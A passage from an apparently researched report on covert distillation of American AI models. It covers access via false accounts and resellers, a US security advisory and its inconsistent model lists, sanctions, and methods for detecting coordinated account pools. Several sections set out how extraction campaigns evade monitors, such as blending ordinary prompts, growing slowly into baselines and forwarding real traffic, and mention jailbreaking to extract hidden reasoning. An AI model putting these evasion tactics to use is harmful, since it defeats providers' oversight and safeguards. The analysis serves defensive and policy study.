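The provider may not be able to rely on its contract either. OpenAI's terms, for example, bind the customer who requested the answers, but a developer who later downloads those answers may never have agreed to the terms. The collection may have its own licence, like Alpaca's ban on commercial use, but the academics who issued it would probably have to enforce it, and few of them have the money or the motive to sue a company in another country.

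Published answers also make it harder to tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer distilled. Mahmood notes that DeepSeek's V3, the model from which R1 was made, often identified itself as ChatGPT, and he treats this as a sign of large-scale distillation. V3 could have learned to do so from answers DeepSeek took from OpenAI, but also from public collections or the many ChatGPT conversations people have posted online.

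Public collections are a poor substitute for direct access to a current model. Alpaca's answers came from a model far weaker than today's, and a developer cannot choose the questions in someone else's dataset. Most American providers now hide their models' full reasoning, so academics usually cannot publish it. Muennighoff and colleagues could publish Gemini's reasoning because the model they used displayed it.

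### The life-science platform

One case in Anthropic's September report involved academic researchers but not distillation. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform for virus researchers that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. They used Claude for their own research, and Anthropic did not allege that anyone trained a model on the answers.

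The platform used a service with zero data retention and routed the scientists' requests through servers in the United States, so the requests appeared to come from a supported country. The platform's developers had separate accounts for their own work. They bought some access from resellers and opened other accounts under invented identities.

Anthropic discovered the platform after an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Its investigators found that the request "would have normally been routed" through the platform. This wording suggests that the request arrived some other way, perhaps through one of the developers' own accounts. In that case, the platform might have stayed hidden longer if everyone had used the zero-retention service.

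The case is good evidence that working scientists use covert access, and that a platform can serve many of them through a few business arrangements. A developer could send distillation requests through the same route. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that these scientists passed the answers they received to an AI company, or that anyone abused a research agreement between their institutions and Anthropic.

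### Who bears the cost of tighter checks

Stricter verification would mainly help against people who pretend to be students or researchers. It would do little about real researchers who share their access, and nothing about published datasets. Every honest applicant would also have to go through it. Toner described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping access easy.

For most students, the checks cause some delay and some loss of privacy. The burden is greater for a student without a passport, or at a small college that the provider's checking service does not recognise. A student who needs a model for one assignment may give up, or buy access from a reseller that does no checks.

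Independent safety researchers may have no employer or university to vouch for them, and their work can look like distillation. Anthropic lists heavy traffic in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts among the signs of an extraction campaign, but a researcher who tests whether a model gives consistent answers will produce both. Some researchers try to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning so that they can report the weakness. A provider that blocks these researchers may learn about such weaknesses only after someone has exploited them.

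Scholars in excluded countries cannot get access by proving who they are, because answering truthfully disqualifies them. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. A ban on all of them therefore stops much harmless work. It also gives these scholars a reason to use resellers, who can then read their unpublished research.

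For advanced biology, Anthropic favours programmes that admit trusted users after checking their accounts and institutions, and keep enough data to detect misuse. The same approach could work for research credits. If the provider stores the exchanges, it can compare them with the project the researcher described, and might notice a student working through a company's list of prompts. Some researchers would object, especially those handling medical records or investigating the provider.

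Providers could also match the checks to the size of the grant. A $100,000 award buys more than a million short exchanges, so it seems reasonable to ask the recipient about outside funding and review how they use the award. Applying the same scrutiny to every $1,000 grant would burden many more people. It might stop an occasional small collection of model outputs, but there is no public evidence that such grants have supplied a large one.

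## What US authorities assert and how the accused reply

Since April 2026, the US government has made the distillation accusations in its own name. This could matter a lot, because intelligence agencies can collect evidence that a company can't, such as messages between engineers at a Chinese laboratory. But the government rarely says publicly where its information came from, and officials and companies have been sharing what they know with each other.

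### From April to July 2026

The House Select Committee on China published its findings in April. Its evidence on resellers, described earlier, came partly from the resellers' public websites and did not cover any model's training data, but the committee still recommended severe penalties. It wanted the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage and the Justice Department to consider prosecutions, according to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

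On 23 April, the White House released a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser. Kratsios wrote that the government had information about industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes him as writing that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking (writing prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Anthropic had reported 24,000 false accounts two months earlier, so the memo's figure may be Anthropic's.

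Kratsios also complained that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February, and the warning added the government's authority to that accusation.

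In July the administration made a more specific claim, that Moonshot had used distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was then winning American customers with its low price. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which he said plays "a vital role" in open development, and objected only to large, covert campaigns. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. His caution doesn't contradict the claim about Fable, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to allege that its models had been copied.

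### The advisory of 8 September

The most detailed government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory (AA26-251A) by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

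Those totals are less informative than the companies' own, since Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone.

The agencies list the routes described in earlier sections: the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators that remove information about the user, transfer stations, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk for teams of developers to share. They add that the companies check the quality of the answers in case a provider has deliberately made them worse.

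Some of the accusations are new. The agencies say StepFun, a Shanghai company absent from the cases Anthropic and OpenAI described, used Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model. They also accuse Alibaba of a campaign in late 2025, months before the one Anthropic reported, that partly targeted customer-service conversations and the creation of images and characters. Finally, they link named companies to Gemini, although Google had declined to name suspects in its best-known case.

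For some models, the advisory names both teacher and student. It says that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on answers from GPT-4o, and Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5. A provider's traffic records cannot normally show which model its answers were used to train. Somebody must have seen Moonshot's training data, read its engineers' descriptions of their work, or inferred the connection from dates and similarities in the models' behaviour.

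The agencies do not say which of these they relied on. Their passages on DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun give no number of accounts or requests, no network addresses, and no dates more precise than "late 2025". The only footnote in the DeepSeek passage cites DeepSeek's own technical report. Providers can look for matching traffic in their logs, but nobody else can test the accusations.

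Some of the advisory's details may come from secret intelligence. China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026) reports that a senior CIA official described Chinese companies in AI and other fields as "legitimate intelligence targets", though the article does not connect the remark with the advisory. Other details look more like they came from a provider's logs. For instance, the agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, for its own software work and inserted instructions to make it behave like a MiniMax product. Anthropic could have learned this from the requests it received. If it did, the advisory repeats Anthropic's evidence and does not independently confirm it.

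### Dates that do not fit

The advisory lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then. Two others, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the name of any OpenAI product, though OpenAI has sold models called GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

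DeepSeek later released updates under the names R1 and V3, and these could explain much of the list. The table shows the first such update released after each of the other eight models.

| American model on the list | Release | Next update to R1 or V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1, six days later |
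| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, experimental version the same day, full version in December |

This reading fits Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews well, but fits the other models less well. DeepSeek would have had only days to use Claude Sonnet 4 in R1, and the last four models came out after R1's final update, so they could only have contributed to V3. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say the collection ended. The advisory also describes R1 as "released in early 2025", which suggests that it means the original version.

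The drafters may have taken a list of every American model DeepSeek was known to have used and attached it to the company's two most famous products. Most of the list has no bearing on how DeepSeek trained the original R1, the model that started the dispute. The exceptions are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which fit the suspicions OpenAI and Microsoft had already raised in January 2025.

The passage on MiniMax has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models used to improve MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out. Here too, the passage could be referring to a later version of M2.

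The agencies' list for Moonshot has eighteen entries and looks hastily assembled. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana" appear separately, although they are two names for the same image model. GPT-3 is also listed, although it dates from 2020 and would have been of little use to a frontier developer in 2025. Another entry is GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download and run under a permissive licence. Moonshot could collect that model's answers without opening an account or evading a regional restriction. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model Moonshot learned from, whether or not Moonshot did anything wrong.

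The claim about Fable 5 and Kimi K3 could be true, but the schedule was tight. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public, then lifted them at the end of the month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Kimi K3 was out by 23 July, when British and American government institutes published a joint test of it. Moonshot would therefore have had to collect Fable 5's answers before the withdrawal or in about three weeks of July. Three weeks is enough to gather a useful fine-tuning set, and Zhipu's alleged extraction campaign took ten days. But the institutes found K3 well below other frontier models at hacking, so it did not acquire all of their abilities.

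These errors make the model lists an unreliable record of what each company trained on, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The agencies' boldest conclusion is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much a company wanted the answers, which doesn't establish how much the answers improved its models. In the training experiments described earlier, returns fell quickly as the dataset grew. To support their conclusion, the agencies would need to show how much worse the models would be without distillation.

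The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's report said the figure covered only V3's final training and excluded earlier research and experiments. Including the price of buying answers would hardly change the figure, since the $256,000 calculated earlier for R1's whole fine-tuning set, at Fable 5.2's price, is less than 5% of $5.6 million. The agencies' objection holds only if the true cost includes what American companies spent building the teacher models. That is a reasonable complaint about who paid for the research, but DeepSeek's accounts would never have included that spending.

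Although Just Security supports sanctions, it wrote after the April memorandum that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The advisory did not show this either. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it just one factor among several, including progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried both views and attributed them only to anonymous sources.

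The best public hint that the agencies are right came later, in November, when Zhipu missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is true, Zhipu could not easily do without answers from American models. But the account comes from a single anonymous source, and in the same month Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones.

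### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies say that the distillation happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than government direction. The government was almost certainly aware for part of the period, because the State Department wrote to Beijing in April 2026 and American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The claim is informative only for 2024 and 2025, and the advisory gives no evidence for those years.

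Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents. It found that Beijing promotes distillation as a way to put small, cheap models into factories, and that a January 2026 policy package from eight agencies supports it. Reuters found no instruction to companies to distil American models, and a factory could just as well use a small model distilled from Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

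One person also told Reuters that Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. If so, the regulator knew companies were worried about this but had apparently not yet given them a clear rule.

### Replies from China

The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the April memorandum as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the advisory, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called on the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Neither reply addressed a particular company or campaign.

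The Commerce Ministry replied at greater length in a statement of 9 September, translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. It calls the accusation baseless and defends distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It also calls the broad regional restrictions in American user agreements unfair, and accuses the US government of using its security agencies to protect private companies. The statement mostly argues that the conduct would be acceptable, and does not specifically deny that the six companies used false accounts.

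In July the ministry said that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones, presumably to suggest that they could not be copies (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). The similar timing is weak evidence, because a developer can collect answers from another company's model in weeks and use them late in training, when most of the work on its own model is finished.

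The ministry's claim that Americans distil from Chinese models is better supported. Several of the training experiments described earlier distilled from Zhipu's GLM. However, Zhipu publishes the weights of those models for others to download. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access on condition that customers do not use it to build competitors, so using the same technique to build a competitor from their models breaks an agreement.

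In private, Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute. According to a US official, they defended distillation at the Chengdu meetings as a standard method but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitment.

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The clearest reply from any of them is Moonshot's July denial that Kimi K3 came from distillation. Their silence does not show whether the allegations are true, since a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to keep quiet.

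Alibaba's own research makes a blanket denial difficult. In an April 2025 paper, which Reuters included in its review, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then training smaller Qwen models on it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had earlier used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a set of 10,750 bilingual examples for a larger Qwen model. Both groups published their methods. The papers show that developers in China, including one of the six companies, trained models on answers from American models, but they are not evidence of false accounts or of collection on the scale that the agencies allege.

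### The charge of hypocrisy

American AI companies trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. Media organisations, artists and other creators have sued them over it, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Many of these people find the companies' own complaints about unauthorised copying unconvincing.

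The authors relied on copyright, while providers mostly rely on contracts that customers accepted when they opened an account. OpenAI's terms assign the output to the customer, so the company cannot easily argue that a Chinese developer took its property. If a provider replied that its customers had agreed to the rule, that would make the companies' treatment of authors look worse, because the authors never agreed to anything.

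The companies also have commercial reasons to complain. Chinese models are cheaper, and American businesses increasingly choose them. Sanctions on Moonshot or Alibaba would remove competitors, whether or not the sanctions improved security. China's Commerce Ministry makes this point, which would be fair even if every accusation were true.

Anthropic's self-interest and its past treatment of books don't show whether 151 million exchanges took place, but they do strengthen the case for having someone without a stake in the outcome examine its traffic records. The US government could examine them, but it has a stake too, because it is competing with China over AI. It released the April memorandum three weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the September advisory shortly before another round of talks.

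### Sanctions and bills

The administration's main threat is to add companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with specified goods and technology without a licence. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation crossed into theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not added anyone to the list over distillation by mid-October. A month later, Reuters still described sanctions as a threat.

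Adding a company to the Entity List might not achieve much by itself. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 on the grounds that it helped China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu was extracting Claude's reasoning 17 months later. A company that already buys access through false accounts and resellers can ignore a rule against selling to it. Full financial sanctions would hurt more, because they could freeze assets and cut off payments, but they would also affect American firms that have built products on Chinese open models.

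In Congress, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. Under the bill, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities that extract American models and the networks that supply them with false accounts, and would then publish a list. Officials would vote on whether to add those named to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their property. Just Security supports this discretion because it leaves room to bargain with Beijing. It also values the required report to Congress, which would cover how much each laboratory depends on distillation. The advisory made claims about this dependence without presenting its evidence.

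The bill had apparently not become law by early December. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Congress could in principle attach it to the annual defence bill, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the three China measures congressional leaders cleared for that bill on 3 December all concern chips and chip-making equipment. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

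The AI Cyber Defense Act, a smaller bipartisan bill from October, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson points out that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models. That would be useful in itself, since the advisory's inclusion of GPT-oss-20b suggests that the agencies have not clearly distinguished the two.

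American companies also want assurance that they can legally work together. Competition law makes lawyers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cautious about how much the companies can share with each other about distillation. Just Security calls on the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that narrow sharing is lawful, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add such an exemption.

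### Chip rules

The strongest measure in force is a Commerce Department rule that does not regulate distillation. Since 19 November, it has required licences for certain arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a data centre may need a licence even for chips it already owns if it starts using them for a company headquartered in China.

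The rule matters here because a laboratory still needs chips to train on the answers it collects. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. In the spring, *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington policy institute IAPS, had called for the government to link its response on distillation to chip access.

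But the two policies can also work against each other. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power like distillation because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times. Tighter chip rules would give Chinese laboratories more reason to train on answers from American models, even though the rules would also make that training harder.

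## Recognising one customer behind many accounts

A limit on each account does little to stop a customer who can open more accounts. Providers therefore try to work out which accounts the same customer controls, without banning honest customers whose accounts look similar. If they fail, they may still find signs of copying in the rival's finished model.

### Why limits per account fail

If a provider limits each account to c exchanges a day, a developer who wants N exchanges in T days needs N/(cT) accounts. With a cap of 100 exchanges a day per account, collecting 800,000 in 30 days takes about 267 accounts. If the provider halves the cap, the developer can open another 267 accounts or take another 30 days.

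At an assumed $5 each, opening another 267 accounts would cost about $1,300, compared with about $70,000 for the exchanges themselves at the nine cents used earlier. The lower cap would also restrict every honest customer who makes more than 50 requests a day. But if each account needed a separate person with real documents, and that cost $500, the extra accounts would cost more than $130,000. The cost of each additional credible identity therefore matters more than the cap.

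Quick bans also raise the number of accounts a developer needs. If each account lasts s days, the campaign needs N/(cs) accounts. In this example, the developer needs 2,667 accounts instead of 267 if each lasts three days. Cutting the cap to a tenth would have the same effect, but quick bans don't affect ordinary customers as long as the provider bans the right accounts.

The campaigns Anthropic has disclosed differ greatly in how heavily they used each account. The table uses Anthropic's published counts, most of which are minimums or rounded figures.

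| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning program | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

Zhipu's rate would be about 1,100 exchanges per account per day if the full 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in those ten days went through the 273 accounts. Pool accounts may also have carried other customers' requests, in which case the provider would have seen more traffic on each account than the table shows.

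Nobody types 860 questions a day, but a programmer who runs coding agents all day could easily send a few hundred requests. A daily cap of 100 requests per account would have slowed Zhipu, but also many working programmers. The average account in Xiaomi's campaign or Moonshot's forwarding looks like ordinary use and would have stayed far below the cap.

### False alarms among a million accounts

A provider could instead score each account for suspicious behaviour and ban those with the highest scores. If 5,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to one pool, a detector that flags 90% of the pool catches 4,500 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 995,000 honest accounts, it flags another 9,950, and only 31% of the flagged accounts belong to the pool. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 995 accounts, and 82% of the flagged accounts belong to the pool.

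Smaller pools are harder to detect accurately. If the pool had only 273 accounts, as Zhipu's did, the better detector would catch about 246 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so about four out of five bans would hit the wrong customer.

The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the test, the odds that a given account belongs to the 5,000-account pool are 5,000 to 995,000, or 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of flagging a pool account divided by the chance of flagging an honest one. For the weaker detector, that ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The odds become 90 to 199, which is again a probability of 31%. To do better, the provider needs stronger evidence about each account, or evidence about many accounts together.

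### Linking accounts

A provider can link any two accounts that share an unusual trait, such as a payment card, then look for large groups of accounts with many links between them. Accounts can also share any such trait for innocent reasons.

| Shared trait | Why a pool may show it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One operator pays for all the accounts | A company pays for its staff |
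| Device or network | The accounts run from the same server | An office or university shares a connection |
| Timing | One program hands out the requests | Many customers schedule jobs on the hour |
| Near-identical prompts | One program writes the prompts | Many people use the same app |
| Narrow range of topics | The developer wants one skill | A class has the same assignment |

Prompts can help link accounts when the operator has hidden the other traits they share. Anthropic gave the example of a general instruction to analyse data carefully, which would look harmless from one customer. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Alibaba's software made the repetition easier to spot because it added the same fixed text to each request.

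Reworded prompts are harder to match. The provider can convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It can then measure how close two prompts are in meaning, even if they share few words.

Weak evidence of this kind can become strong when combined across many accounts. Suppose the requests from each account in a linked group are 1.05 times as likely if the group is a pool as if the accounts belong to separate customers. One account provides almost no evidence, but independent likelihood ratios multiply, and 1.05 multiplied by itself 200 times is about 17,000. Even if only one in a thousand of the groups the provider examines is a pool, the odds that this group of 200 is a pool are about 17 to 1.

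The multiplication is valid only if each account adds separate evidence. If 200 honest students use a homework app that puts the same instructions in front of every question, their prompts resemble each other because of the app. Once the provider has seen one student's prompts, the other 199 add almost no evidence. The correct ratio stays near 1.05, and a provider that calculated 17,000 would ban all 200 students. Real groups fall somewhere in between. If 200 accounts provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the ratio is about 2.7.

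### Detectors that watch one customer

Research on detecting extraction began with single accounts and simple models. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) protected two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for road signs. Their program measured how far each new image was from the customer's earlier images. They expected these distances to follow a bell curve for ordinary customers. The extraction methods of the time generated artificial images at controlled distances, which distorted the curve.

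PRADA detected every earlier extraction method without a false alarm. It caught one attack on the digit classifier after about 120 queries, but another took more than 5,000. But it raised many false alarms when an honest customer sent a series of photographs of the same road sign, as a self-driving car might. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could avoid detection by splitting the queries among enough customers.

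The method also depends on the queries being artificial. *D-ADD* (2025), a later paper on defences, points out that PRADA may miss an attacker who uses natural images from the same source as other users' images. The alleged distillation campaigns are closer to that case, since their prompts are ordinary requests for code or analysis.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested PRADA on text. It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so an alarm did not help identify attackers. SEAT, an early detector that looks for pairs of very similar images, flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers.

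One defence against attackers who use many accounts is to ignore who sends each query. *FlowGuard* (2026) scores each query by how unusual its content is, so spreading queries over 100 customers gives the attacker no advantage. But it protects programs that detect intrusions in energy systems, against attackers who use artificial inputs. It may not work as well for Claude, because a well-written coding question isn't unusual even when an attacker sends it.

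### Looking at all the traffic together

Liu and colleagues proposed comparing a whole batch of requests with past traffic. Their detector converts 1,500 recent prompts and batches of earlier, legitimate prompts into embeddings. To compare the recent batch with an earlier one, it adds together the average similarity within each batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result is near zero if both batches have the same mix of prompts, and a large result means that the mix has changed.

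In tests on fourteen pairings of attack prompts with honest ones, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the prompts came from an attacker, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth did, and 59.0% of batches in which a twentieth did.

On five of the pairings, when attackers sent a twentieth of the prompts, detection fell from 74.4% with batches of 1,500 prompts to 1.2% with batches of 100. A provider that looks at too little traffic at once can therefore easily miss a small pool.

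These tests were not very realistic. Most of the honest prompts came from research datasets such as film reviews and news articles, and the attack prompts came from published extraction experiments. Real customers' prompts vary much more. An alarm also applies to a whole batch, so the provider would still have to find out which accounts caused it.

The detector also relies on past records that are free of attack traffic. When attack prompts made up 5% of the supposedly honest reference data, it raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest batches. A provider whose logs contain months of undetected distillation could have the same problem.

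### Looking for accounts that change together

The most thorough public test is in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), by Snigdha Chandan Khilar, an independent researcher. Khilar assumes that the operator has hidden all payment, network and device traits, leaving the provider with only the prompts. Khilar used data from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each network address as an account.

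The method summarises the topics that each account asks about in a week and compares them with the previous month's traffic. It then looks for accounts that differ from normal in the same way. For example, fifty accounts that all begin to ask more school mathematics questions than usual would stand out as a group, even if none of them was extreme. The method scores the most closely matched group and raises an alarm if its score is higher than those of almost all the top groups from past weeks.

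Khilar added 50 fake accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user, to every week's traffic. Khilar developed several detectors on earlier data, froze the designs, and tested them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The table shows how often each of the three main detectors raised an alarm because of the added group. The best one compares only the direction in which an account differs from normal and ignores the size of the difference.

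| Added group | Best detector | Other two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pool that asks mathematics questions from a dataset | 100% | 86% and 97% |
| Same pool with ordinary questions mixed in | 57% | 0% and 0% |
| Pool that uses real users' prompts, chosen to be hard to detect | 4% | 0% and 0% |
| Ten honest accounts that run a standard mathematics test | 100% | 87% and 97% |

All three raised false alarms in slightly under 2% of cases without an added group, about twice Khilar's target rate. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing in the earlier weeks.

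The last row is the most awkward for a provider. A company that tests a model from ten accounts looks exactly like a pool collecting training data, because the detector detects a coordinated change of topic but not the reason for it. This leads to Khilar's central argument that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of honest users in the same week, and that a provider can learn how coordinated its honest users are only by measuring its own traffic.

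WildChat is much closer to real use than film reviews, but it is consumer chat. API traffic, where companies run the same software thousands of times a day, may well contain more coordination among honest accounts. The false accounts also made up 14% to 50% of accounts in the main tests, whereas a pool of 5,000 in the example of a million customers is 0.5%. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or below, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms rare.

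The method works better when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Given 30% of a pool, which a provider might identify from shared payment cards, it found between 96% and 100% of the whole pool. That result is optimistic, because Khilar gave the program the size of the pool and chose the alarm threshold using the test data. Still, it suggests that providers could sensibly use payment or network records to identify the first accounts and prompts to help find the rest.

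If a campaign grows slowly, its traffic can become part of the detector's baseline. When Khilar made a pool grow gradually during the weeks used to set the alarm thresholds, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two detectors' rates fell almost to zero. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness. A provider can reduce it by comparing new traffic with an older, protected sample, although the sample will gradually go out of date as real customers' habits change.

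### Patience and the price of hiding

Over time, a provider may still detect a campaign that differs only slightly from honest traffic. If D measures how far a week with the campaign differs statistically from a week without it, a provider with a false alarm rate of α needs on average about ln(1/α)/D weeks to detect it. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, that is about nine weeks, and halving D doubles the wait. The developer may have finished training by then, since Zhipu's alleged extraction took only ten days.

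A student model may also learn less from answers to prompts that look ordinary. Khilar tested this by training a model with 360 million weights on the answers each type of campaign would collect. With 3,000 easily detected mathematics questions, the student gained 10.4 percentage points on a school mathematics test. With the best campaign that escaped every detector, it gained 4.4 points, or 42% as much. On a different task, Liu and colleagues found that choosing less conspicuous prompts cut a student's accuracy from 76% to about 67%.

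These experiments are small. Khilar's student answered only 400 test problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers. The penalty for hiding also disappeared when the student already had the skill and only had to learn how to present its answers. A frontier developer's model would already be able to do school mathematics, though it might lack the harder skills that the alleged campaigns sought.

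A company that forwards its own customers' requests doesn't have to invent realistic prompts, so Moonshot's alleged forwarding is the hardest case to detect. Suppose honest groups that look exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks. Then no detector with a false alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. If α is 1% and such groups appear in half of weeks, that limit is 2%.

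Forwarded traffic may not exactly match honest traffic, though. An account carrying several strangers' conversations could jump between subjects in a way a single person rarely does, and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded only selected customers' traffic. Khilar did not simulate forwarding, so nobody has publicly tested whether these differences are large enough to use for detection.

Providers can also test a group of accounts they suspect by slowing it down at random times and watching whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulation, this test caught every pool that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts between 82% and 98% of the time. The test took twelve weeks and would have slowed any innocent customers in the group.

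*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a method that aims to make extra accounts less useful without identifying them. Models choose their answers partly at random, and the method coordinates those random choices across accounts. Each customer still gets answers of normal quality and variety, but a collector who combines many accounts gets less variety than expected. The experiment used image requests spread over 50 accounts, so the method remains unproven against pools of accounts that collect code or reasoning.

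### Watermarks that pass into a student model

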